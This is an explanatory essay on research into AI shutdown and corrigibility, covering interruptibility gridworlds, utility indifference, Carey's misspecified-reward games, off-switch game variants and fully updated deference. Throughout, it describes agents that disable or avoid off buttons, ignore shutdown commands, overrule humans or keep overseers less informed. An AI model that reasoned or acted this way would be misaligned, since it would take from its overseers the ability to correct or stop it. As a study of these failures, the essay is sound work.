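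An interrupted run scores −100, so an agent that leaves the button alone averages 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25, even before counting the steps to the goal. An agent that takes the detour to use the button reaches the goal every time, so its average reward is much higher.

The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counted the reward only from uninterrupted runs. By this score the direct route is best, because the detour only wastes steps. They called the score an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility that could fail if the agent knew in advance whether it would be interrupted.

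The researchers tested A2C, which learns on-policy, and Rainbow, an off-policy program descended from Q-learning. Both were recent at the time and used small neural networks. The researchers trained each program in 20 runs of a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button, which lowered its hidden score by only 4 points. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

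Rainbow's result depended on which move it recorded during an interruption. When the agent tried to move left along the corridor, the interruption replaced that move with a move up. The researchers had to change Rainbow so that it learned from the move up, which the agent actually made. If it had recorded the attempted move left, it would have learned that moving left in the corridor often fails. The interruption would then have looked like an obstacle in the warehouse, which an off-policy learner has good reason to remove.

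The test measures indifference and can't measure the kind of deference in the off-switch game. In the accompanying story, the agent has to stop to avoid colliding with other warehouse workers. But the grid contains no workers, and the interruption happens at random with a 50% chance. Stopping therefore prevents no harm and gives the agent no information about whether its route is good. Robbie would head for the button here, for the same reason he bypasses a Harriet who presses at random, and he would get a lower hidden score than Rainbow. Leike and colleagues mentioned uncertainty about the reward as another proposed solution, but neither program they tested included it. A test of deference would need interruptions that were more likely when continuing would do harm, and an agent that could work out why they happened.

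### Indifference, ignorance and uncertainty

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) sorts the ways of countering an agent's resistance to shutdown into three kinds. *Indifference* changes the reward so that the agent does not care whether it is shut down. *Ignorance* makes the agent behave as if the shutdown were certain not to happen. *Uncertainty* is the approach used in the off-switch game.

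They used Q-learning as their example of ignorance because it ignores the chance that someone will change its later behaviour. But they listed Orseau and Armstrong's paper under indifference, because adjusting rewards in the same way can produce versions of popular algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions. The paper belongs in both groups, since Sarsa needs a corrective reward after an interruption and Q-learning does not.

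Indifference and ignorance differ little, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof about effective disbelief showed for events that the agent can't influence. Uncertainty differs more from both, because it makes a press of the off switch useful to the agent, while the other two methods keep the press from affecting the agent's plans.

Ignorance has its own drawback. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can change their own future policy. A realistic agent predicts its later actions from the policy it will have by then, while an ignorant one predicts them from its current policy, even if it is about to change that policy. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function, and an ignorant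 agent doesn't foresee them. Their examples of self-modification include a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

Another of the 2017 gridworlds tests for this kind of carelessness. The agent can collect gold worth 50 and, on the way, drink a flask of whisky worth 5. After drinking, it moves at random 90% of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the drink as though it would still walk straight to the gold afterwards. When the researchers gave it Sarsa's update rule, it learned to walk around the flask.

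Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms from their off-switch experiment on a smaller version of the whisky test, and none behaved well in both. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa, which had left the switch alone, drank the whisky, while the two that had disabled the switch did not drink it. An algorithm can behave well in both, but only if its designers decide which changes to its behaviour it should ignore. In the whisky test, they could record the move the agent chose instead of the random one it made, and Q-learning would then learn that drinking makes its moves unreliable.

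An agent that is uncertain about its objective could in principle make this distinction itself. Harriet's press depends on what is good for her and a drunken stumble does not, so the agent has a reason to accept the press and avoid the stumble. But an agent that judges interruptions by how much it can learn from them can also decide that it would learn very little from a particular one. In their review, Everitt and colleagues noted that such an agent may ignore a shutdown command from someone who is likely to choose badly, and that researchers disagreed about whether this was desirable or a flaw.

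## What happens when the robot's reward model is wrong

A robot that defers in order to learn uses the model its designers gave it to estimate how much it would learn. Carey built a series of small games to test what happens if that model contains a mistake. People most need an off switch in that case, when the system is malfunctioning and ignoring other instructions. In these games, neither uncertainty about objectives nor utility indifference reliably kept the switch working.

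### A sign error the robot does not suspect

Carey adapted a model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). At each step the human recommends an action, and the robot decides whether to take it. As in CIRL, the robot tries to earn reward for the human, and only she knows θ. Here θ is the only number missing from the formula for her reward. The robot learns about θ from her recommendations, assuming that she recommends the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

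Carey added an off state, which the robot can enter only from certain *button states*, and allowed the robot's formula to be wrong.

In the simplest game, the robot chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky action, worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot has the correct formula with probability 0.9; otherwise, its formula has a sign error and reads 2 + 52θ. The robot does not know that an error is possible.

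According to the faulty formula, the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. This does no harm if θ is 0, when both formulas give 2, but it costs her 50 if θ is 1. A faulty robot and a θ of 1 coincide with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which contributes

0.05 × (−50) = −2.5

to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can't make up the loss. If the human always recommends the better action, a working robot earns her 2 or 1, depending on θ, and the whole game is worth

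0.9 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05.

She would do better not to use the robot at all.

The human can't correct a faulty robot by recommending the safe action. The robot believes the risky action is best for either value of θ, so it can explain her recommendation only as one of her rare mistakes. Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether a robot could tell an irrational person from one who cares about something missing from the robot's model. Hadfield-Menell answered that in some cases it could not. The same behaviour can fit either explanation, and choosing between them requires a further assumption about what is good for the person.

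The result depends on the figures Carey chose. If the chance of a sign error were below about 5.9%, the human would gain on average. The game therefore shows that an undetected error can outweigh everything the robot does well, but not how often that would happen in practice.

### A switch the robot can ignore or avoid

Carey then added a button state on the path to the risky outcome so that the human could recommend shutdown before any damage occurred. Shutdown was worth 0. The table shows the results for this game and the later versions.

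| Version of the game | Faulty robot when θ is 1 | Expected reward for the human |
|---|---|---|
| No off switch | Takes the risky action | Negative, whatever she does |
| Robot decides whether to shut down | Ignores her | Negative, whatever she does |
| Robot hard-coded to shut down on command | Shuts down | 0.9 with a simple strategy |
| Hard-coded, but can avoid the button state | Avoids it | Negative, whatever she does |
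| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | 0, because working robots shut down too |
| The same, with indifference, and avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 with the same strategy |
| The same, with indifference, and avoidance pays a little | Avoids it | Negative, whatever she does |

Merely offering the robot the option of shutting down makes no difference. The faulty robot compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on.

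Hard-coding works better. The human recommends the safe action first, then recommends shutdown if the robot reaches the button state. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one heads for the risky outcome but earns 0 because the hard-coded rule shuts it down on the way. The average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The human could raise it to 1.45 by allowing the risky action whenever θ is 0.

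The protection disappears if the robot can avoid the button state. The robot knows that it is hard-coded to obey and believes that the human occasionally makes mistakes. It expects the risky action to be worth 28 on average, so even a chance of less than 1% that she will shut it down by mistake is a reason to stay away from the button. Robbie reasoned the same way when he was certain that a booking was good and Harriet pressed the switch at random. Here, however, the human's judgment is sound, and she looks unreliable because of the robot's model.

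### Utility indifference in the same games

Carey tried a version of Armstrong's compensation on the hard-coded robot, in which a robot that shuts down receives whatever reward it would have expected from continuing from the button state. Its choice of route then depends on small differences in reward between the routes. If passing through the button state yields slightly more, the faulty robot does so and the human can stop it. If avoiding that state yields slightly more, the robot stays away, which brings back the 5% chance of losing 50.

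Carey thought that a small gain was as realistic as a small cost, because the robot might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources. In both games, the robot can also remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, so he concluded that this form of indifference doesn't meet one of the requirements in *Corrigibility*, that a robot preserve its shutdown behaviour in the agents it builds.

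He called his version of indifference very naive. Another version would base the compensation on what the robot could earn by avoiding shutdown altogether, which would remove the advantage of the detour. But the robot would then value shutting down as much as its best alternative, so the theory would often not determine which it chose.

In a footnote, Carey considered breaking these ties by having the robot defer to the human. He objected that the robot would then defer in every button state, and wherever else its actions could change the probability of shutdown, which would undermine the reason for giving it autonomy. He left this problem unsolved. How serious it is depends on how many of the robot's choices are tied. The designers want the robot to defer at the off switch, but a capable robot might affect its chance of being shut down through almost anything it does.

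### Uncertainty in the wrong place

None of this contradicts the proof in *The Off-Switch Game*, which applies to a robot that thinks its action might be harmful. The faulty robot is very uncertain how much good the risky action will do, but it does not think the action could do harm. It believes the action is worth either 2 or 54, which gives a standard deviation of 26. That is close to the 29 for Robbie's belief that the hotel room is worth anything from −40 to 60, but Robbie's range includes bad outcomes that Harriet could prevent.

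Milli and colleagues had proved more generally that a robot acting on its average estimate of θ, given all the orders so far, earns at least as much on average as one that obeys every order. Carey pointed out that this theorem assumes the robot's beliefs about θ are correct. The faulty robot's beliefs are wrong, and further recommendations do not bring them closer to the truth, so it can lower the human's reward by overruling her.

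Carey noted that an error in the prior would have the same effect, and that a badly chosen discount rate could cause related problems. Suppose the robot has the correct formula but starts out nearly certain that θ is 0. If it also believes that the human recommends the wrong action 0.5% of the time, it will ignore her recommendation of the safe action whenever its prior probability that θ is 1 is below about 1 in 10,000. If that prior is exactly 0, no number of recommendations can change its belief.

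### Could the robot doubt its own formula?

A defender of the off-switch approach can reply that the designers should have given the robot some doubt about its formula. This works well in Carey's first game. Suppose the faulty robot gives a 10% chance that the sign is wrong and again assumes that the human recommends the wrong action 0.5% of the time. If she recommends the safe action once, the robot becomes about 91% sure that the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and it follows her advice. Even if it starts with a 1% chance of a sign error, her recommendation raises the probability of disaster to 50%. The risky action is then worth about −11 on average, so the robot still chooses the safe one.

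Simulations by Milli and colleagues also suggest that designers should err on the side of including too many features in a robot's reward model. In the simulations, the human's reward was a weighted sum of ten features of each action, and the robot had to learn the weights from her orders. Robots whose model left out some of those features obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary at first but eventually outperformed the obedient robot.

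Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a robot whose reward model is missing features can end up "confidently wrong" and may disobey from the first round. He thought designers should let a robot weigh its own judgment against the human's only if they had identified what matters for the decision well. Otherwise the robot should defer, at least for a long initial period. He also said that a richer model requires people to provide more information before the robot becomes useful.

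Carey answered that adding one possible error protects the robot only against that error. To be safe in general, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable. Designers would have to rely on approximations that were free of bugs and let the robot learn the important facts in every situation where its goals might turn out to be wrong. Carey accepted that the theorems would apply if designers could manage all that.

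*Inverse reward design*, a method that Hadfield-Menell developed with Milli and others, avoids having to list every possible mistake in the reward. The robot treats its reward function as evidence about what its designers wanted, given the environment they had in mind. In Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers write a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and then somebody sends the robot to Hawaii, where there is lava. The original environment had no lava, so the value the reward function assigns to lava had no effect on the robot's behaviour in that environment. The robot therefore has little reason to trust that value.

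The same reasoning could help in Carey's game. If the designers had tested the robot only when θ was 0, they couldn't have noticed the sign error, since both formulas give 2. A robot using inverse reward design would recognise that nobody had tested the part of the formula involving θ.

That recognition is not enough to keep the robot safe. Hadfield-Menell explained that a robot maximising its average reward might still walk through the lava, because an unfamiliar surface could as easily be good as bad. The robot also has to be averse to risk, and the designers have to specify what it should do when it is unsure. The method relies on a correct account of the original environment and of how designers choose rewards. The robot's uncertainty would not cover a bug in that account, just as it did not cover the sign error.

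### Checking the model against the human's orders

Milli and colleagues proposed *policy mixing* as a way for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. The method combines the robot's own judgment with blind obedience and phases out the obedience over time. In one version, the robot obeys every order for a fixed number of rounds, then acts on its own estimates.

They used this trial period to test the robot's model. For each order, the robot checks whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. The robot they studied acts on whichever weights best fit the orders, so it follows its first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. If the robot would have rejected many of the orders on this basis, the human probably cares about something its model can't represent, and it goes on obeying her indefinitely. In their simulations, a trial period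 of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features. Robots with complete models did as well afterwards as they would have without the test.

If Carey's first game were repeated, this test should reveal the sign error when θ equals 1, which is when the error matters. The human would keep recommending the safe action, which is never the best choice under the faulty formula.

Carey, who treated policy mixing and the test as a single proposal, objected that the test can miss errors in other parts of the robot. In his example, the human repeatedly chooses between a better action and a worse one, but the robot's model treats both as the same action. Whenever the robot takes that action, it performs the worse one. During the trial period, it sees the human choose this single action every time, as it predicted, so it passes the test. It then performs the worse action forever, and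 the losses grow without limit. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore instructions to shut down while recording complete agreement with the human.

This example is artificial, because a robot that confused shutting down with carrying on would probably reveal the problem in other ways. But any such test compares the human's orders with the robot's description of them, so it can't detect a difference that the description leaves out.

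### What the Berkeley researchers did with the problem

Neither Hadfield-Menell nor Russell seems to have published a direct reply to Carey. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), discusses Soares and colleagues and Orseau and Armstrong in its section on corrigible systems but does not cite Carey. An adviser on a later post, *cirl corrigibility is fragile*, commented that, as far as they knew, the Berkeley researchers had never believed their framework solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. The adviser considered misspecification a real problem but added that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others.

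In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell proved that, under fairly general conditions, a robot will eventually cause people arbitrarily large losses if it keeps optimising a fixed reward function that leaves out part of what they care about. One of his remedies is for people to check on the robot at regular intervals and either update its reward function or switch it off. His analysis assumes that they can switch it off. The next chapter uses the off-switch game to explain why a robot would accept such oversight. That explanation depends on the robot having a good enough model of what people want, and Carey's objection concerns this dependence.

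### A small module that works when the rest does not

Carey did not expect a shutdown button to survive every possible fault, since some part of the system has to work for the button to do anything. He wanted that part to be as small as possible. His proposal was a simple shutdown module with code that engineers could rigorously verify. The surrounding system would have to meet three conditions, even if its reward function, its prior or its list of available actions contained errors:

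1. The module can override the system's actions when it detects a shutdown command.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

MIRI presented the proposal as an additional line of defence, which a system would need even if it learned its utility function from people.

Verifying the module's code would show only that the override works. The other two conditions concern the incentives of the rest of the system, which may be the faulty part. In Carey's games, the hard-coded switch always works when the robot reaches it, but the human still loses whenever the robot finds a way to gain by avoiding it. Utility indifference comes close to meeting the second condition but not the third, and the off-switch game meets the third only if the robot's model allows for the possibility of harm.

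Carey thought it "quite feasible" to describe a suitable system within the CIRL framework, though he did not describe one. He returned to the question with Tom Everitt in *Human Control* (2023), which proves that a CIRL agent will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to, if four conditions hold: the agent knows what the human values, it can control whether it shuts down, it knows everything about the situation that the human has observed, and the human never requests a shutdown when staying on would be better. A robot with a sign error in its reward formula would not meet the first condition, though the paper does not claim that all four are necessary.

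*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a class of environments that contain an off switch, catastrophic actions and a way for the agent to replace its own rewards with a much larger constant. It proposes giving the agent several reward functions in strict order of priority. Those for safety come first and rule out certain actions before the agent considers its task. An error in the task reward then can't outweigh the value of obeying a shutdown command, although an error in the safety rewards could still cause the agent to disobey.

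## What happens when the human errs, knows less or is costly to ask

Carey's robots bypassed the human because their reward formula contained an error, but a robot with a sound reward model may bypass her too. The proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the human judges the action correctly, that she knows everything relevant that the robot knows, that the game lasts one round and that asking her has no downside. Later researchers dropped these assumptions and found cases in which the robot does not wait for her. This is often hard to call a fault, because in many of these models the human does better on average with the robot that doesn't wait.

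### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

A human can refuse a good action or approve a bad one. Wängberg and colleagues treated these mistakes separately and concluded that the robot's choice depends on five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action is good, G its average benefit if it is good and L its average harm if it is bad. Let r be the probability that the human refuses a good action and a the probability that she approves a bad one. Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and waiting is worth

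p(1 − r)G − (1 − p)aL.

Waiting is therefore better than acting when

(1 − p)(1 − a)L > prG.

The left side is the harm she prevents on average, and the right side is the benefit she blocks by mistake.

For Robbie and the hotel room worth between −10 and 90, p is 0.9, G is 45 and L is 5, so he asks Harriet when 0.5(1 − a) > 40.5r. If she never refuses a good room (r = 0), he asks her even if she approves 99% of the bad ones. If she catches every bad room (a = 0), he still stops asking once her refusals of good rooms reach the earlier limit of about 1.2%.

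If the robot's numbers are right, Harriet would want it to book without asking her. When she refuses 5% of good rooms, asking is worth about 38.5 and booking is worth 40. But a cautious person is also the most likely to stop a robot whose numbers are wrong.

Game theory assumes rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues represented a human who makes a mistake as a rational player who wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon called this artificial in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). The model is poor psychology, but this does not affect the arithmetic, because when there are only two options, a person who picks the wrong one makes the same choice as a player with opposite preferences.

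Wängberg and colleagues presented their result as valid for any belief and any kind of irrationality, but because the formula uses averages, it is exact only if the chance of a mistake is unrelated to how much is at stake. The noisily rational human does not meet this condition. In the earlier break-even case, where μ and σ are 10 and β is 5, the five averages give acting an advantage of about 0.86. A robot using the formula can therefore bypass someone it should ask. To correct this, the formula should use the average benefit of the good actions she refuses and the average harm of the bad ones she stops.

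### Obedience and value

A robot that receives many orders from the same person can use the earlier ones to judge the latest. Suppose someone always wants the same one of two parcels, and each day she names the right one with probability 0.8. A robot that follows every order is right 80% of the time. On the third day, a robot that delivers whichever parcel she has named most often is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

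of the time. It disobeys the third order in 16% of cases. In four-fifths of those it corrects her mistake, and in the rest, 3.2% of all cases, it overrides a correct order.

Milli and colleagues studied this trade-off in general. They defined a robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it expects to get by using its own judgment instead of obeying. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As a robot learns the human's preferences, it comes to follow her orders only when they are right, so in the parcel example its obedience eventually falls to 80%. The less reliable the human, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

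A strictly obedient self-driving car would let a child switch on manual driving by accident. But a car that gives too much weight to its own estimate might not let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow.

How the robot learns also affects how obedient it is. The theoretically best robot starts with a prior and averages over everything the human might want. Milli and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignores the prior and adopts whichever preferences best explain her orders. This second robot follows her first order whenever the best robot would, and sometimes when it would not. It also acts the same way if it misjudges how error-prone she is, because the mistake multiplies all its estimated preferences by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The same mistake can change what the best robot does.

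Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should for now "err on the side of obedience". Another reason for caution is that their model assumes a person's preferences never change. If the person in the parcel example changed her mind on the third day, the robot would treat her new order as a mistake.

### Answers the robot has reason to doubt

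Harriet may know exactly what she wants and still give Robbie a misleading answer. Neth notes that a noisy channel could turn a "yes" into a "no", Harriet could lie to gain something, or she could be deceiving herself about what she likes.

Designers could try to make Robbie believe that Harriet's answers are always right. Neth objects that many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate picture of how people behave. Freedman and Gleave add, in their 2022 post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, that if Harriet approves a subtly harmful plan by mistake, a robot that believes she can't be wrong will draw false conclusions about what she values and act on them later.

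The worse Robbie thinks a mistake would be, the more human error he can expect and still ask. Neth takes up an example from Russell's 2019 book, a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that people would welcome the plan, in which case it is worth 100. If the robot values an unwelcome plan at −1,000, it asks people first as long as their answers are wrong less than about 9% of the time. If it values an unwelcome plan at −10, it stops asking once the error rate passes about 0.1%.

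A robot with a reasonable prior may be right to overrule an unreliable answer. Neth accepts this, but notes that the same reasoning can look terrible if the prior is strange. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those preferences is probably just as hard. Neth also rejects the reply that failures to defer would be rare, because misleading answers are common and a single failure could be irreversible.

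As the hotel example showed, a robot that is glad to hear Harriet's answer may still refuse to be bound by it. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse even to listen. One version of Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which Neth cites, starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose a booking gains 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 5, and Harriet's answer is wrong 10% of the time. To this agent, booking at once is worth

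−5 + 0.9² × 15 = 7.15.

If it listened and Harriet refused, it would think the room equally likely to be good or bad and would cancel, because booking would then be worth −5 + 0.5² × 15 = −1.25. Listening first leads to a loss of 5 with probability 0.01, to 0 with probability 0.18 and to a gain of 10 with probability 0.81. Its value is

−5 + 0.99² × 5 + 0.81² × 10 = 6.46.

The agent books without hearing her, because it knows that a mistaken refusal would put it off.

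Designers could avoid building such agents, but many people care especially about worst cases and may want their machines to do the same. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of single values can also turn down free information.

None of this gives a robot a reason to bypass Harriet in the original game, as long as she judges correctly and her decision takes effect automatically. This holds even if the robot is especially averse to bad outcomes or doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly.

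### When the human can't choose between two options

Benavoli and colleagues wanted to model how a robot would learn someone's preferences with real machine-learning methods. In their game, a human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot estimates her taste from them and then considers replacing her usual recipe with a new one. It can cook the new recipe, keep the old one or let her decide.

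The human sometimes picks the worse of two similar recipes, so a robot that is certain of her taste never lets her decide, as in the original game. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. Three of the four learning methods tracked the uncertainty in their estimates, and robots using them sometimes deferred. The fourth produced only a best estimate, as an ordinary neural network might, and the robot using it never deferred.

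The practical advice is to avoid learning methods that ignore uncertainty, because a robot using one acts as if it were certain even after seeing very little evidence. But Benavoli and colleagues count every decision not to defer as disabling the off switch, which is too strong for many real machines. A kitchen robot that adds butter without asking may still stop when someone tells it to.

The model also allows for a human who can't tell two recipes apart when their values to her are close. If asked, she says either will do, and a small penalty is deducted because her answer is imprecise. Suppose the new recipe is worth 5.3 to her, the old one 5.0, and the penalty is 0.1. A robot that asks gets either 5.2 or 4.9, depending on which recipe it cooks. A robot that knows her taste doesn't ask, because it gets 5.3 by cooking the new recipe straight away. This is hardly a safety failure, because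 she would not notice the difference.

If the robot is uncertain, asking has two expected values, one for each way of settling an "either" answer. Suppose these are 5.1 and 5.4, and the robot's best choice without asking is worth 5.2. Benavoli and colleagues analysed two rules for this case. Under the strict rule, the robot defers only if the lower value is at least 5.2, so here it decides for itself. Under the lenient rule, it is enough for the higher value to reach 5.2, so the robot asks. The lenient rule may give the human a slightly worse dinner, but it keeps her involved more often.

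A human may also have several goals that she can't combine into one number. If the new risotto tastes better but is less healthy, neither recipe is better in every respect. Under the theory, the robot then rejects an option only if another is clearly better, which in many cases leaves it undecided. Benavoli and colleagues expected that a robot would be more uncertain about several goals than about one, and so would defer more often. Designers would still have to choose what the robot does when it is undecided.

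### When the robot knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, gave the human and the robot each some private information. They kept the other favourable assumptions: the human is rational, both share a payoff, the robot loses nothing by asking, and the game lasts one round.

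The first example is about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant knows whether it has legacy or modern code for the job. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth in each case, and not running it is always worth 0.

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
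| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 she refuses, since running the code is worth −1 on average. On version 2.0 she agrees, since it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is

(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code at once and ask only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to

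(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

The human is no worse off in any of the four cases when the assistant asks less. The outcome changes only for legacy code on version 1.0, which now runs. She would have refused it because she didn't know it was safe. Given the payoffs in the table, she would want the assistant to act without asking.

But she could do better still if the assistant told her which code it had. She would then refuse both bad combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant could ask every time. More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell her all of it, there is a best plan in which the assistant always defers. They also proved that if the assistant knows everything the human knows, or she can tell it all of that, there is a best plan in which it never defers.

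Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer to her less. In a second version of the example, her system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant may have code A or code B.

| Human's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. If she sees the full number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She then knows that any question concerns code B, so she refuses only on version 1.0. The payoff rises to

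(1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 4/3.

If the assistant still asked every time, her extra knowledge would raise the payoff only to 7/6.

The human can infer something about what the assistant has seen from the fact that it asks. When she is better informed, the two may be able to divide the work differently, and the best division may involve fewer questions. Here, though, a user on version 1.1 now loses 2 whenever the assistant has code A, which she would have refused when she knew less.

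Adding possible messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking. These games show that such situations can exist, but Garber and colleagues left open how often they arise in practice.

They also considered a human who does not think about why the assistant is asking. Giving her more information can then lower the shared payoff, so the assistant could gain by keeping her less informed. This is more worrying than running a safe piece of code without asking, because it gives the assistant a reason to weaken her oversight.

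Garber and colleagues explained why deference might still matter when bypassing the human raises the payoff. The payoff that the two players try to maximise may leave out some of what the human cares about, so the plan with the highest payoff may not be the one she would choose. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the same game and includes a reward for deference among its higher-ranked safety rewards. In the file example, an assistant that always deferred would give up the extra 3/4 unless it could also tell the human which code it had.

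Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, showed how private information and a cost of asking can together cause real harm. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab is worth −840 to the operator. Had the shelf been sound, it would have been worth 430. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden problem, so to her the grab is worth

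0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49.

She would approve if the robot asked. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack topples.

The operator and the robot both have sensible reasons for what they do, but nobody would want this outcome. The harm disappears if the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. She then learns about the bracket from the question and stops the grab. The robot does not know how much she minds a toppled stack, but given her understanding, asking is worthwhile if the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%.

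The operator can also learn from one toppled stack that the robot's grabs are dangerous. The robot can keep asking even though she ignores the first question, so that she learns from it and stops the next grab. Tong proved that if the robot thinks it likely enough that she minds, this is better than never asking.

Tong's robot can only ask or proceed. The robot in the original off-switch game can also switch itself off, and would do so if it expected the grab to do more harm than good. The example therefore applies best to machines that must carry out their instructions unless a person intervenes.

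### Repeated questions and their cost

Freedman and Gleave extended the off-switch game to many rounds. Suppose a robot has two possible actions and 100 rounds. It proposes the first action, and the human tells it to switch off. In the one-round game, it would have nothing to gain by staying on. Now it has 99 rounds left and another action to propose. If that action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −4 each time, and the human judges correctly, staying on is worth

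99 × 0.5 × 4 = 198.

The robot does nothing for the rest of the first round and proposes the second action in the next. It disobeys her order to switch off but does not carry out the action she rejected.

The model gave the human no way to reject one action without ending the game. Freedman and Gleave added a third answer, "wait", with which she tells the robot to drop the proposed action but stay on. A rational human would then choose "off" only if nothing the robot could do was worth having, so the robot would have no reason to stay on once she chose it. This fix depends on her choosing correctly between "wait" and "off".

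A person who can judge a single action well may make many mistakes about a plan with dozens of steps, and a robot that knows this has more reason to overrule her. Freedman and Gleave suggested having the robot ask about each small step instead. A commenter on the post doubted that small steps are always safe to judge, and gave a deliberately silly example in which people approve each bit an AI sends over the internet without understanding what the whole message will do.

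Asking about every step also takes a person's time and attention. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would almost never do anything unwelcome, but would be so annoying that nobody would use it.

When asking has a cost, a robot asks only if it expects the answer to be worth more than that cost. Suppose a question costs 0.2 units and an ordinary household action has a 1% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Asking would prevent an average loss of 0.1, so the robot doesn't ask. Over 1,000 such actions, its owner loses about 100 units from mistakes but saves 200 in questions. If an action instead has a one-in-a-million chance of doing a million units of harm, asking prevents an average loss of 1, so the robot asks. A considerate assistant would behave the same way, but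 the robot's decision depends on its estimate of a very small probability. If it thought the chance of disaster was one in ten million, it would go ahead without asking.

A robot that is certain of its objective is indifferent to asking a rational human when there is no penalty for communicating. Benavoli and colleagues proved that with any penalty, it never asks. They advised people who want to keep an off switch not to penalise the robot for communicating.

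Freedman and Gleave were unsure whether to call a robot corrigible if it sometimes acts without asking but always stops when told to. They proposed treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and asking how far a robot can depart from the strict definition before it becomes dangerous. Many of the failures in their examples were mild, since the robot usually paused or looked for more information instead of carrying out the plan the human had rejected.

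## Whether deference survives once the robot has learned

In the off-switch game, Robbie waits for Harriet because she knows something he does not. Once he has learned all he can about what she wants, he learns nothing new from her decision and has no reason to wait for it. This objection, known as *fully updated deference*, applies even if Harriet never makes a mistake and Robbie loses nothing by asking her.

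The fullest statement of the argument is Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which describes research as it stood in 2017. Researchers first noticed the problem while analysing a possible alternative to utility indifference. Scott Alexander explained the argument to a wider audience in a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He described the argument as a reply by MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Alexander also published Russell's objections to the post and Yudkowsky's answers.

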